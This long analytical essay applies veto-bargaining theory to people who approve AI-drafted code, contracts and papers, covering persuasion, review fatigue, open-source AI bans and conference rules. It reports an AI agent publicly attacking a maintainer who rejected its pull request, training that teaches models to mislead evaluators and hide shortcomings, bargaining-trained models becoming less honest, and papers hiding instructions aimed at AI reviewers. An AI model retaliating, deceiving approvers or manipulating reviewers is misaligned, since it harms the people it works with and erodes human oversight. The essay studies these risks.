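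Agents also do not always treat instructions as the models assume. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, proposers set an upper or lower limit on what an intermediary could offer. Allowing for the offers that the limits ruled out, intermediaries responded to a limit much as they did to a suggestion they could ignore. They apparently took it as a hint about what the proposer wanted. If a veto holder tells her agent to accept nothing above 0.4, he may therefore aim for 0.4, which would suit her. But if she sets a generous limit to be safe, she may get no more than that limit.

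### Ratification by a tougher body

A negotiator can also keep her own veto and add somebody else's. If a treaty needs the approval of a parliament as well as a government, the proposer has to satisfy both. In the running example, a government at 0.4 would accept up to 0.8. If the treaty must also pass a parliament whose decisive member is at 0.2, the proposer can get no more than 0.4, and the government gets exactly what it wants.

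The political scientist Robert Putnam put this idea at the centre of his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. He described international negotiation as a game on two levels, in which leaders bargain with each other and then have to win approval at home. He called the set of agreements that would win approval a country's "win-set". A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that she would like to accept an offer but could never get it approved. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture, because the argument goes back to Schelling. A small win-set also makes it more likely that the negotiators will reach no deal.

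Ratification is safer than full delegation if the parliament turns out to be keener on change than the government, because the government can still reject a bad offer itself. But ratification does not protect the government against a parliament that is too tough. It also helps only when the government and the parliament judge a proposal along the same dimension. A parliament that objects to a treaty for unrelated reasons may block it without pushing the terms in the direction the government wants.

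A group can create a tougher ratifier by requiring a larger majority, without finding tougher people. Suppose the status quo is 0 and the members of a parliament have ideal points spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, so the median member is at 0.4.

| Share of members who must approve | Decisive member's ideal point | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Two-thirds | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Three-quarters | 0.2 | 0.4 |

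The median member does best under the three-quarters rule, even though it takes away her power to approve anything without the more reluctant members. According to Cai and Cont, Haller and Holden showed in a formal model that a group whose members disagree may want such a rule for this reason, but that the rule can also block agreements the median member would like. If the status quo were 0.3, only five-eighths of these members would want any increase. The rule would then block every increase, including an offer of exactly 0.4.

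The evidence from real negotiations is mixed. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a collection of case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson in 1993, found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and that the tactic usually failed when they tried it. One difficulty is that a leader who stirs up opposition at home cannot easily calm it once she has the deal she wanted. Another is that foreign governments can read her country's newspapers and estimate for themselves what its parliament would accept.

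Constraints that leaders do not choose may matter more. *In View of Ratification* (Hug and König 2002) found that, in the talks that led to the Treaty of Amsterdam, governments facing harder ratification at home were better at keeping unwelcome issues out of the treaty. This supports the conjecture in part, because keeping an issue out preserves the status quo, which a government with a veto could have done without a tough ratifier, though perhaps with more harm to its diplomatic relations. To show that a tough ratifier wins what the halfway delegate wins in the model, a study would have to find treaty terms that moved closer to a government's ideal point because its parliament was harder to please.

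## What changes when the proposer is an AI system

AI systems now draft much of what people approve, such as changes to a company's software or offers in a sale. The bargaining models apply only to the extent that the drafter, or whoever directs it, wants something different from the approver. In the running example, the status quo is 0 and the veto holder's ideal point is 0.4. A drafter that shares her ideal point proposes 0.4, and she needs no tactics. A drafter with an ideal point of 0.5 proposes 0.5, and she still gains 0.3. Her gain disappears only when the drafter's ideal point reaches 0.8, the most she will accept.

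The drafter and the approver may want different things because the drafter works for the other side, as a seller's agent does when it writes offers to a buyer. A drafter meant to serve the approver may also have picked up other aims in training. But many bad drafts are mistakes. If an assistant has misunderstood its user, rejecting the draft corrects the misunderstanding, and a better draft should follow without bargaining.

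### Predicting what people will accept

A veto holder could gain from a reputation, or from rejecting an early offer, because the proposer did not know her limit. A proposer that knows her limit can offer exactly that, which leaves her no better off than under the status quo, as with a bare veto.

Even a rough prediction can remove most of a moderate veto holder's gain. In the earlier example, the veto holder is either moderate, with a limit of 0.8, or extreme, with a limit of 0.4. If the chance that she is extreme is 60 percent, the proposer makes the mild offer of 0.4. Suppose he also has a forecast of her type that is right 80 percent of the time. When it points to a moderate, the chance that she is extreme falls to 27 percent, so he offers 0.8. With the forecast, a moderate's average gain drops from 0.4 to 0.08. A forecast that was right less than 60 percent of the time would not change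 his offer.

Language models predict people's opinions fairly well. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used two-hour interviews and survey answers to simulate 1,052 American adults. In the 2026 revision, the simulations matched 72.8 percent of people's answers to other questions in a survey of social attitudes. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time. But always choosing the most common answer matched 59.3 percent, so much of the accuracy comes from knowing what people in general think. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also warns that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual.

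Choices involving money were harder to predict. When Park and colleagues had people play five economic games for real stakes, the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions over demographic details alone. The simulated players came closer than the real ones to rationally maximizing their earnings. A drafter with the same bias would expect people to accept stingy offers that they in fact reject, though none of the five games tested this by asking players to accept or reject an offer.

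In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied decisions closer to a veto holder's. They tested how well 120 pairs of models predicted 10,050 choices that people made in games, including whether to accept offers from an AI opponent. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version that its developer had trained further to give answers people approve of. In games with several rounds, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The further-trained models predicted better in one-shot games and in the first round of longer ones, before people had anything to react to.

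Ordinary AI assistants have been trained further after the base model stage, so they may mispredict an approver whose decisions depend on how they have treated her before. This gives the approver little protection, because a company that wanted better predictions could use a base model or train one on its customers' past decisions. People also reveal useful information themselves. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that a shopping agent needs to know something about its user to be helpful, while the main thing the seller doesn't know is the most that the user would pay.

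### Persuading the approver

*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) studies a veto holder who, unlike those discussed so far, does not know what she wants, such as a legislator voting on a subject she knows little about. The proposer decides what evidence she will see by choosing a test in advance. He has to let her see the true result, but he can choose how much the test reveals.

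In the main model, the veto holder's loss grows with the square of the distance from her ideal point, and she accepts any increase up to twice her expected ideal point. Suppose the proposer's loss grows in the same way, his ideal point is 1 and the status quo is 0. The veto holder's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Without evidence, she expects it to be 0, so she accepts no increase.

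The proposer does best with a test that reveals only whether the veto holder's ideal point is above −1/3. It is above −1/3 two times in three, and her expected ideal point then rises to 1/3, so he proposes 2/3 and she accepts. If she had privately known her exact ideal point, he would have made the same proposal, but she would have accepted it only one time in three. The additional approvals come from veto holders with ideal points between −1/3 and 1/3, who would have rejected 2/3 if they had known their ideal points. On average, she gains nothing with the proposer's test, but she would have gained something with full private knowledge.

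Kim and colleagues also show that the proposer should sometimes reveal nothing. In their main model, he should do so whenever the veto holder's ideal point cannot lie below the status quo. But if her loss is the distance between the outcome and her ideal point, as in the running example, revealing some evidence may still help him.

The veto holder in this model takes the proposer's motives into account, so on average his evidence cannot leave her worse off than the status quo, but real persuasion can. If a drafter convinces her that her ideal point is 0.45 when it is really 0.4, her limit rises from 0.8 to 0.9. She then accepts an outcome of 0.9, which is 0.5 from her true ideal point, while the status quo was only 0.4 away.

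AI systems are now better at persuasion than skilled people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade someone. On questions of British policy, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When participants could donate from a £1 bonus, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

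The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

Among people contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect someone who approves a proposal on the same day and cannot easily undo it. An expert approver may be harder to persuade, since AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

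Experience with a bad adviser does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed difficult questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser with a record of being right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 percent of the time. Someone who approves a contract or a budget may not find out for years whether the advice was good, and may never find out.

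### The effort of rejecting

An approver who wants to reject a draft has to find what is wrong with it and often explain the problem too. If this work is equivalent to a loss of 0.1 for her, her limit rises from 0.8 to 0.9, as it does for a president who loses popularity by vetoing. AI drafters can add to this work simply by producing more.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests are proposed changes to code that colleagues can review before the company adopts them. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. Compared with early 2025, their volume had grown to 3.1 times its level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

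| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that the company adopted hardly changed, and reversals and quick repairs gave no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Lighter review may therefore have been a sensible way to save effort, since these tools were serving the company's interests. The same review habits would give a drafter with different aims more room to pursue them.

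Review has not declined equally everywhere. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey in which 79 percent of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. An approver who does this may be getting her evidence from the same kind of system that wrote the proposal.

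Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans for whole tasks. People evidently use their veto when a decision is large enough to be worth their attention.

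The 97 percent figure does not show that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless, and in the basic model a veto holder approves everything because the proposer has already allowed for her limit. A better test is to see whether people reject an unacceptable request. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

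The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, people getting tired of answering would explain the decline over a session.

A drafter facing such an approver has reason to overreach. In the running example, with the proposer's ideal point at 1, an offer of 0.8 gains the drafter 0.8 for certain. If the approver catches only 13.6 percent of unacceptable proposals and a rejection has no further consequences, an offer of 1 gains the drafter 0.86 on average. That offer usually passes and leaves her 0.6 from her ideal point, which is worse for her than the status quo. She would have to catch more than one in five unacceptable proposals to make overreaching unprofitable.

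### When dependence worsens the status quo

An approver can usually reject a single AI draft with little loss, because the AI can write another within minutes. If she stops using the AI altogether, she has to do the work herself or find someone who can, and this becomes harder the longer she has relied on AI. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that sustained reliance can erode the skills people need to check AI's work. Staff may also have left, and nobody may remember how the older parts of a system work.

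If a firm lets its own drafting staff go, the status quo in the model falls, say from 0 to −0.2, and the drafter can get the veto holder to accept 1 instead of 0.8. She still has her veto, and nobody has misled her about the proposal. Like Romer and Rosenthal's voters with their dilapidated bridge, she accepts it because rejecting it would leave her with something worse.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much broader version of this process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's work and participation. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs, and people will have less power to correct them. Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system seizes control, because an organisation that refuses to hand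 work over to AI may lose out to those that accept.

In bargaining terms, people could keep every formal right to reject proposals while the result of rejecting them got steadily worse. Each step might look reasonable to the person approving it, because the loss appears only in later negotiations. Kulveit and colleagues argue that current trends could lead to this, but they do not measure how far the status quo has already moved. Depending on an AI drafter does less harm if people can easily switch to a competing one, because one company's system then cannot set the terms alone.

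### How language models bargain

A drafter with all these advantages can still bargain badly. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Fuad Ali, 2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of one language model each represented a different group. Each copy was told to get the most for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another made the only offer, and all three had to approve it. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

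| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Result of a rejection | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting group's representative voted no, so the proposer's group got 41 when it could have had 57. This outcome was typical. In 6 of the 60 games where the proposer saw only the payoffs, the request and a reminder that it needed three votes, it reached an agreement that helped everyone. When it also saw how many groups would gain under each plan, it did so 31 times. Across both versions, the requesting representative vetoed all 83 offers that would have hurt its group.

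The proposer behaved like Miller's short-sighted legislature, which passes its favorite bill and then has it vetoed. It had no second offer to make, so it was not holding out for better terms. A simple count made it much better at predicting the vote, so this weakness may not last. Ali used Qwen3-Next-80B, a model much weaker than the strongest available in 2026.

Telling a model what the other side wants does not always help it either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery and warranty. Some received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They understood it and referred to it early in their reasoning, but often used it to please the other side without asking for enough in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than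 when neither had one. The first price mentioned by either side influenced the final agreement much more than what the two sides valued did.

An AI drafter that could predict an approver's limit might not exploit it, but this seems to depend on how its developer trained it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training models to gain more from bargaining made them stronger bargainers and less honest. When both sides received this training, the results favoured the seller and the total gain fell.

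A veto holder who announces a threshold also needs the drafter to take her seriously. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models announce what they would do before each round of several games. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, and the resulting payoff differences lasted through all ten rounds. The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. A threshold that brings a concession from one drafter may therefore have no effect on another.

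Models vary just as much when they hold the veto. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gave twelve models a series of offers and varied what they would get by rejecting. Only one model set its lowest acceptable offer where the payoffs implied. Another accepted every offer, taking 10 points over a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. A proposer would learn nothing about that model's interests from its past answers.

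Repeated rejection does not reliably show a model where the other side's limit lies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargaining over a supply contract took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. They relied on rules of thumb, and some kept haggling over the price after they had settled the quantity. None of these experiments let a person bind herself to a threshold or showed the AI proposer a record of her earlier rejections, so how the proposer would respond to these tactics is still largely a matter of inference.

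### Offers that software cannot improve

A person who calls an offer final can change his mind after a rejection, but a program can be written without that option. Suppose a drafter's code makes it propose 0.8 once and then stop, whatever the answer. If the veto holder can read the code and knows that nobody can alter it, she has to choose between 0.8 and the status quo. The drafter would avoid the problem Coase described, in which a seller cannot help lowering his price later.

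In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea of "program equilibrium", in which each party commits to a program and the programs can inspect one another before they act. A program can make its offer depend on what the other party's program would do, which is more than a person can credibly promise. Software can also commit very quickly, perhaps before the veto holder has made any pledge. If both sides commit to incompatible terms, they are deadlocked, as they would be with any other form of commitment.

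*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that such commitments can fail when the other side cannot fully inspect the code, or when someone can modify it after the inspection. Both problems apply to language models. Nobody can reliably predict a model's offers from its billions of numerical settings, so a simpler program would have to enforce the commitment by blocking any proposal outside fixed limits. The company that runs the model can usually rewrite that program too. Cryptography can prove that a party fixed its plan in advance and has not changed it since, but it cannot by itself make the party carry out the plan.

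The operator would have to give up control of the program to bind the drafter firmly, for example by handing it to an independent party with no authority to change the terms. Few people who use an AI system through a website could check whether the operator has done this. For them, the system's "final offer" is only as firm as the operator's unwillingness to change it, and they have good reason to test that.

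## Which tactics people could use against AI drafters

The bargaining models suggest four tests for any tactic that people might use against an AI drafter:

- The drafter, or whoever instructs it, can see the tactic before writing the draft. Otherwise it proposes 0.8 as before.
- The approver cannot easily undo the tactic once an attractive draft arrives. If she can waive her threshold, she will waive it for 0.7.
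- She can afford to reject the draft and live with the status quo.
- The drafter or its operator responds to a rejection with something better. Otherwise rejecting only preserves the status quo.

### Open-source projects with rules on AI

Open-source software is a good place to study public thresholds because the rules and many of the rejections are visible. Anyone can propose a change to a project's code, and its maintainers decide whether to adopt it. Robles and German (2026) explain in *You can contribute if you* that preparing a change used to take effort, which limited the number of proposals and gave maintainers some evidence that a contributor was serious. AI removes much of the effort of preparing a change but not of reviewing one. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) say the resulting burden has led projects to experiment with special rules.

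Few of these rules are bans. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these policies, 14.9 percent forbid AI in code contributions and 83.3 percent permit or encourage it, usually with conditions. About two-thirds require a person to understand the work, test it or otherwise be substantially involved, and nearly half require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

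The programming language Zig has one of the strictest bans, covering code, problem reports and comments. Willison (2026) quotes Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, who reasons that Zig's core team reviews changes mainly to develop contributors who may later become trusted colleagues, and that reviewing even a perfect AI-written change does nothing for that. A ban justified this way can survive improvements in AI that would make a ban based on poor code harder to defend. Zig's founder, Andrew Kelley, used both arguments to defend the ban in an interview reported in InfoQ's *Andrew Kelley Interview* (2026).

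Anthropic's Bun, a program for running JavaScript, keeps its own modified copy of Zig. Bun's developers changed that copy so that Bun compiles four times as fast. The change looked attractive for Zig, but they said they did not plan to offer it because of the ban. A Zig developer said the project would have refused it anyway, since it has implications for the language itself. Zig may therefore have lost less from the ban than it seems. The ban also did not bring Zig a better offer, because Bun could keep its own version.

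Libreboot, which makes software that starts up a computer, could not keep its ban on AI-written code. It builds on another project, coreboot, that accepts such code. According to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026), keeping it all out could have forced Libreboot to maintain its own versions of other people's software, and it lacked the resources to do so. In November 2026 it switched to reducing AI-written code where practical. It dropped one feature because the fix for it was AI-generated, so users lost an automatic way to set battery charging limits. But its founder plans to adopt code that he suspects AI helped to write, if the quality is good enough, because it could replace proprietary Intel software.

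Most of these thresholds are weak on the second test because maintainers can change their own rules at any time. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy and found that half had changed at least once. One project removed its ban, while Meilisearch, a search engine, made its rule stricter. Hora and colleagues quote a Meilisearch rule that required contributors to disclose AI use, but by November 2026 Open Source Says No, a website that lists 30 projects with bans, was quoting a Meilisearch rule against any AI-generated content from outsiders. The EFF, a digital rights group, decided against banning AI use in its own projects because it is now so common that a ban would be impractical to enforce.

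It is hard to tell how far bans reduce AI-written submissions. cyrneko, a maintainer of the small social media project Wafrn, reports no AI-generated pull requests since the project's ban. But maintainers can count only the ones they recognise, and a small project may have received few before the ban.

The rules do make rejection easier. Of the 188 measures against low-quality AI work that Hora and colleagues found in the policies, 91 involve closing pull requests, often with little or no review. A maintainer who can close a pull request without comment does not have to find and explain its faults. But these maintainers mainly want fewer bad proposals and are not bargaining for a larger share of a gain, so their experience is better evidence about whether people can keep to a threshold than about how much they can gain by doing so.

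### Conferences that limit AI-written papers

In 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried to enforce a ban on AI-written text in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI in their research, but only for copy-editing and similar small changes in the paper itself. The chairs ran the submissions through a commercial AI detector. NeurIPS (2026) announced that they had rejected 178 papers outright, 18.4 percent of the total, and that another 123 would face rejection unless their authors provided evidence of their own work, such as earlier versions of the text.

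The chairs kept to their rule, but it does not seem to have deterred many authors. The table shows the share of papers in which the detector attributed at least half of the text to AI. The ban did not apply to the datasets and evaluations track.

| NeurIPS track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Datasets and evaluations | 5.6% | 43.7% |

Both shares rose by about 40 percentage points. The share for position papers might have risen further without the ban, but the comparison provides no evidence of that. Authors may respond more next year, now that they have seen the chairs carry out the threat. They may also learn to stay below the limit, since in a small test the detector never flagged passages that were at most 20 percent AI-written.

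STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors and reviewers to use AI for its 2027 meeting but requires evidence that a human author understands the paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to solve important open problems that they do not understand. Each author may submit at most five papers, which are public and carry the authors' names. An author must explain each paper in a 20- to 30-minute video. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

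The 99-member programme committee voted for these rules and the conference's steering committee approved them, so a reviewer who likes a paper cannot waive them alone. The chair can consider requests for exceptions. Submissions still rose, from about 800 in each of the two previous years to 1,665 listed in November 2026, although some may have dropped out at the video deadline. STOC had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules.

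A limit on papers per author does not limit the number of authors. The machine-learning conference ICLR allowed each author at most 20 papers, and newcomers one, yet ICLR's submissions reached 60,000, up from 20,000 a year earlier, according to STOC's document. The video requirement is more promising because it makes authors put back some of the effort that AI removed.

A gatekeeper can also choose a threshold that is easy to check. Cohen (2026), who directs the social science preprint server SocArXiv, reports that the server turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Moderators could apply this rule without working out who or what had written a paper. The rule gave them relief while they drafted a lasting policy, but it also excluded good papers about AI.

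### Laws that reserve a decision for people

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might try to get around this by having an employee sign whatever its software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

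International statements usually have less force. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is public, but neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it.

Rules like these protect the veto but don't set an acceptance threshold. An official who must approve every decision in person can still approve all of them, just as most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command when they saw one.

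### What a written threshold leaves out

A drafter can meet a written threshold and make its gains on terms the threshold does not cover. Suppose a contract has two terms, a price and a rule on the use of customer data. On each term, the status quo is 0, the approver's ideal point is 0.4 and the drafter's is 1. Each side's loss is the sum of its distances from its ideal points, so the approver's loss under the status quo is 0.8. Without a threshold, the drafter offers 0.8 on both terms, and the approver gains nothing over the status quo.

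If she binds herself to reject any price above 0.4, the drafter offers 0.4 on price and 1 on data. Her loss falls to 0.6, so she gains 0.2. A threshold on both terms would have gained her the full 0.8. If the contract has a third term of the same kind and her threshold still covers only the price, the drafter sets both other terms at 1. Her total loss is 1.2, the same as under the status quo, and the drafter does as well as it would without the threshold.

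AI makes this easier, because a drafter can write long contracts and try many versions at little expense. The approver can protect herself by rejecting any draft that changes a term she has not listed, but she will also reject some changes she would have liked. She could also set a limit on the overall result, such as the total cost of a contract over five years. That limit covers more terms, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether she has kept her word.

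Some proposers can avoid the gatekeeper by publishing their results themselves, in which case a conference's rules on authors and videos do not affect them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its AI-written work on 372 mathematical problems directly onto GitHub and withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day.

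### Who remembers a rejection

A veto holder can build a reputation with an AI drafter only if the other side retains information about what she rejected. A language model does not normally change from one conversation to the next, so it has no information about her earlier answers unless it receives a record of them. The record might be notes kept by an agent or logs kept by its operator. A developer may also use past approvals and rejections to train the next version of the model.

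Rejecting an AI agent's work can lead it to attack the reviewer publicly, as happened in a 2026 dispute over matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Its maintainers require a person who understands any new code to take part in submitting it. When an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change, the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces his account of the agent's response. The agent published an article attacking his character. In a second post, it listed as a lesson that some people will block AI submissions regardless of technical merit. It later apologised but went on proposing changes to other projects.

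As in the reputation models, the agent formed a belief about what kind of veto holder Shambaugh was. But it responded by trying to make rejection more painful for him instead of improving its proposal. Shambaugh did not give in, though he thinks such an attack would work on some people.

In a later post under the same title on The Shamblog, Shambaugh says the agent's anonymous operator reported supervising it very little. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 percent chance that it attacked him without being told to. The operator also reported switching between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent's memory consisted of files that it could rewrite. Even a company that wanted to learn from Shambaugh's rejection of the agent would have had trouble connecting that rejection to the agent's later behaviour.

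Some maintainers try to put their rejection into an agent's memory. Hora and colleagues quote the rules of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, which tell fully autonomous agents to update their memory so that they leave the project alone in future. This is an easy way to make a threshold visible, though nothing forces an agent to obey. An agent that does obey cannot come back with a better proposal.

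A company that develops a model or runs a drafting service deals with customers for longer than any single agent does. It can change what the drafter proposes to everyone, and it loses money if customers leave. A large customer can therefore build a reputation with the company by repeatedly rejecting the same clause. But the company, like a long-serving legislative leader, also has reason to test whether the customer will keep rejecting it, because it can use what it learns in every later contract.

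### When rejections train the drafter

Reputation changes a proposer's beliefs about the veto holder but not the proposer's own aims, whereas training on approvals and rejections can change the AI drafter itself. If enough people reject 0.8 and accept 0.4, the next version may propose 0.4, even to people who would have accepted 0.8. The drafter does not need information about who rejected what or why.

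This kind of training rewards whatever gets approval. Suppose that on a hard task, drafts that admit their shortcomings are approved 60 percent of the time, and drafts that hide them 80 percent. Training on approvals then favours hiding shortcomings, even if the developer and the users all want honest drafts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators who had little time, but no better at giving correct answers. The evaluators also became more likely to approve wrong answers.

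Careful audits could reverse the incentive to hide shortcomings. Suppose the approver audits one in ten of the drafts she has approved and always finds a hidden shortcoming if there is one. If she approves 80 of every 100 drafts that hide something and 60 of every 100 open drafts, hiding gains the drafter 20 approvals but leads to 8 discoveries. Hiding is then worse for the drafter only if each discovery takes away more credit than two and a half approvals bring in. If she audits one in twenty, each discovery has to take away more than five approvals' worth of credit. An approver who can seldom check what became of a draft therefore needs severe penalties, and she depends on the developer to apply them.

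### Why scattered users cannot hold out together

One person's rejection has little effect on a drafter that serves many people. Suppose 1,000 users each receive an offer of 0.7, and the operator lowers later offers in proportion to the share of users who reject. If all of them reject once, later offers fall to 0.5. Each user gives up 0.1 now and gains an extra 0.2 on every later proposal. But if only one user rejects, later offers fall by just 0.0002. She would need more than 500 further proposals to recover what she gave up, so she has reason to accept and hope that others reject.

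Users also cannot easily see what one another are doing, because most contracts and offers are private and people reject drafts for many reasons. The side that runs the AI can see much more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. Walmart can compare all their answers, while a supplier normally knows only its own.

Open-source maintainers can share a record more easily because they work in public. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, put people who submit bad AI-generated work on a public list, which blocks them from contributing again. Other projects can use the list. But Hora and colleagues found only three cases of public denunciation among the 188 measures. Someone on a list may also be able to start again with a new account.

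### Courts, regulators and professional bodies

An institution that holds the veto for many people can overcome the problem of scattered users because, like Schelling's insurance company, it has a stake in how later cases turn out.

After the American actors' strike of 2023, a new contract required studios to get performers' explicit permission before making digital replicas of them. According to The Next Web, it also barred studios from replacing contracted human work with AI-generated performances. An actor may give permission for a replica in order to get a part, but no single actor can waive the rule on replacing human work, so that rule is harder to get around. The union is a tough delegate because its members' jobs are at stake, but for the same reason it may block uses of AI that audiences would welcome.

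A professional body without a contract has to control something else that people want. The Academy that awards the Oscars has adopted rules on AI in acting and writing, which matter only to film-makers who hope for an Oscar. Codeberg, a non-profit site that hosts open-source projects, including Zig, can refuse to host a project. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that Codeberg's members voted 358 to 144 in July 2026 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, meaning software that people create largely by instructing an AI. A maintainer who comes to like such a project cannot exempt it, but its developers can move to another site.

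Regulators can go further, since they can bind a whole industry and may be able to inspect a system before people use it. But companies have a strong interest in influencing regulators, and a new government can replace a regulator's leaders or change its instructions. Judges are usually harder to remove, and they publish their reasons, so a drafter's operator can see what they are likely to reject. However, courts have to wait for someone to bring a case. The SCHUFA ruling came more than five years after the data protection law took effect, and many people may have accepted an automated decision in the meantime.

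### AI reviewers and negotiators

People can also delegate to their own AI system. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes an experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for the company's staff. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 people took part, each with a budget of $100. Two of the four parallel marketplaces used only the stronger Opus model, and the other two mixed it with the weaker Haiku. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* notes that the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. It recommends giving weaker models an automatic check on whether each deal is profitable.

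An AI negotiator therefore helps most when it is at least as capable as the one it negotiates against. If a company can afford a better agent than its customers, the customers may lose by letting their agents accept offers. *The Automated but Risky Game* noted in 2025 that few studies had examined how consumers' agents fare against those of businesses.

An AI reviewer does not tire as people do, and Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But a drafter can sometimes manipulate an AI reviewer in ways that would not work on a person. ACM MM (2025) records that in December 2025 the steering committee of a multimedia conference voted on how to treat papers with hidden instructions meant to influence AI reviewers, and that one option was to reject them without review.

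A reviewer may also share the drafter's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one public test, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A reviewer from a different company may help but does not guarantee independent judgement.

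Suppose a person misses 40 percent of unacceptable drafts and an AI reviewer misses 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent of unacceptable drafts get past both. If the person also misses everything that the AI misses, 10 percent get through and her check adds nothing. The result is the same if she trusts the AI and signs drafts without reading them, because the AI's review has then replaced her veto.

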